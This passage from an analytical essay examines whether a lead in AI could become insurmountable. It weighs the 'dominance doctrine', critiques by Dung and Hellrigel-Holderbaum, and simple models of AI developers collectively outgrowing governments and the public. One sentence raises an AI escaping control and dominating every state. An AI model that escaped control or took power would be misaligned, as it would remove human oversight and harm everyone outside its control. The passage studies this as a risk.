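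These cases suggest that a state can hold a large temporary lead without turning it into lasting control, and that its rivals may get through the dangerous period unharmed. They are weak evidence about AI, though. The United States had few bombs at first and had to deliver them by plane, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Atomic bombs also couldn't help design better weapons. The United States used its four-year lead to build a larger arsenal, but a lead of that length in self-improving AI might produce many new kinds of weapon, as well as defences against the old ones.

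The monopoly also ended because the Soviet Union could catch up. A leader in AI might be able to stop its rivals from catching up, and some people think they wouldn't catch up even if the leader didn't try to stop them.

### Whether any lead becomes insurmountable

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Under this doctrine, that actor could then use its AI to develop weapons and defences that overcome nuclear deterrence, and force everyone else to stop their own AI programs. An Anthropic pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on similarly predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

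Measured gaps since then have both widened and narrowed, so they don't yet support this. They don't refute it either, because no developer has fully automated its research.

*The three main doctrines* describes progress as compounding exponentially, so that any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow. This account is incomplete, because if all developers improve at the same exponential rate, the absolute gap grows but the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. The ratio would grow if automation accelerated the leader's progress by more than rivals could offset through copying, but crossing the automation threshold first doesn't guarantee this.

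Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead in capability is enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels, where an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate only rivals still at level 15. The dominance doctrine seems to assume instead that at some level, AI defeats anything weaker, including AI just one level below.

This is largely a disagreement about m. Suppose each level is 1.26 times as capable as the one before. If m is 10, a one-level lead gives a 91% chance of winning. If m is 1, the leader needs a ten-level lead for the same chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so better AI might not produce those weapons quickly.

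They also think such a large lead would be hard to build. If each advance at the frontier takes more compute and data than the last, followers need less of both to catch up than the leader needs to advance. A well-equipped state could probably also steal the leader's trained model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably keep out the most capable states. Stealing the model would keep a follower close only if the follower could also run and improve it.

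Their last argument is that a very fast intelligence explosion might leave nobody in control of the leading AI, so no state would have gained a decisive advantage. That is a good reason not to want to win such a race, but the balance of power still might not survive, because an AI that escaped control might dominate both the leader and its rivals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of this conclusive, and they lower their estimate of what racing is worth only modestly. They illustrate the choice with payoffs for two states:

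| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

In the standard argument for racing, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 4, and each state gets 2 if both race. This table lowers those payoffs to 3 and 1. A state then no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The case for holding back therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, and that deterrence or agreements can reduce the likelihood further.

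### Developers against everyone else

Developers as a group could come to dominate everyone else, even if no developer ever dominates the others. Suppose developer A has 2% of some resource that matters for power, developer B has 1%, and governments, other companies and the public have the remaining 97%. A and B double their amounts every year, while everyone else's grows by 10%.

| Year | A's share | B's share | Everyone else's share | A relative to B |
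|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2 |
| 5 | 25% | 13% | 62% | 2 |
| 8 | 52% | 26% | 21% | 2 |
| 10 | 62% | 31% | 8% | 2 |

The balance between A and B never changes, but their combined share of the total rises from 3% to 92% in ten years. A alone passes half of the total without gaining on B. Someone who compared only the leading developers would see a stable race and miss the growth in their combined share.

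Compute may already be moving in this direction, as Epoch's projection for Anthropic and OpenAI illustrates. But a company's share of compute doesn't necessarily match its share of power. Governments make laws, command armies and can seize a data center with more compute than all of their own combined. Companies also need permits, electricity and customers. A company's power over a government depends on how much the government needs what the company has and whether it can get it elsewhere.

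Governments increasingly buy AI capability from companies. Patell and Guest note that the US government gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. If officials depend on a company's model to understand their strategic environment, they may struggle to judge the company's advice.

Foreign governments may see a company's power as part of its country's power. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If a lead gives a company more influence over the US government, the Chinese government could therefore see that lead as one for the United States.

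Similar growth rates among developers give outsiders some protection. If one developer refuses to sell to a government or raises its prices, another can offer nearly the same product, so neither developer can threaten the government on its own. This protection disappears where the developers want the same thing, such as weaker regulation. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

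Close competition can also push developers to give AI systems more control over company decisions. A company that insists on human review may lose ground to an equally capable rival that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a separate risk, in which people gradually hand over power to AI systems that do what they are told. The developers could then keep their relative positions while the people who run them also lose influence.

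A balance of power can be stable and still be bad for everyone outside it, as it was when the great powers kept each other in check after the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted. Instead, they divided much of the world among themselves.

A common limit on developers could protect everyone else's share without reducing one developer's lead over another. If A and B both slowed to 10% growth after year 5 in the table, everyone else would keep 62% of the total, but A would still have twice as much as B.
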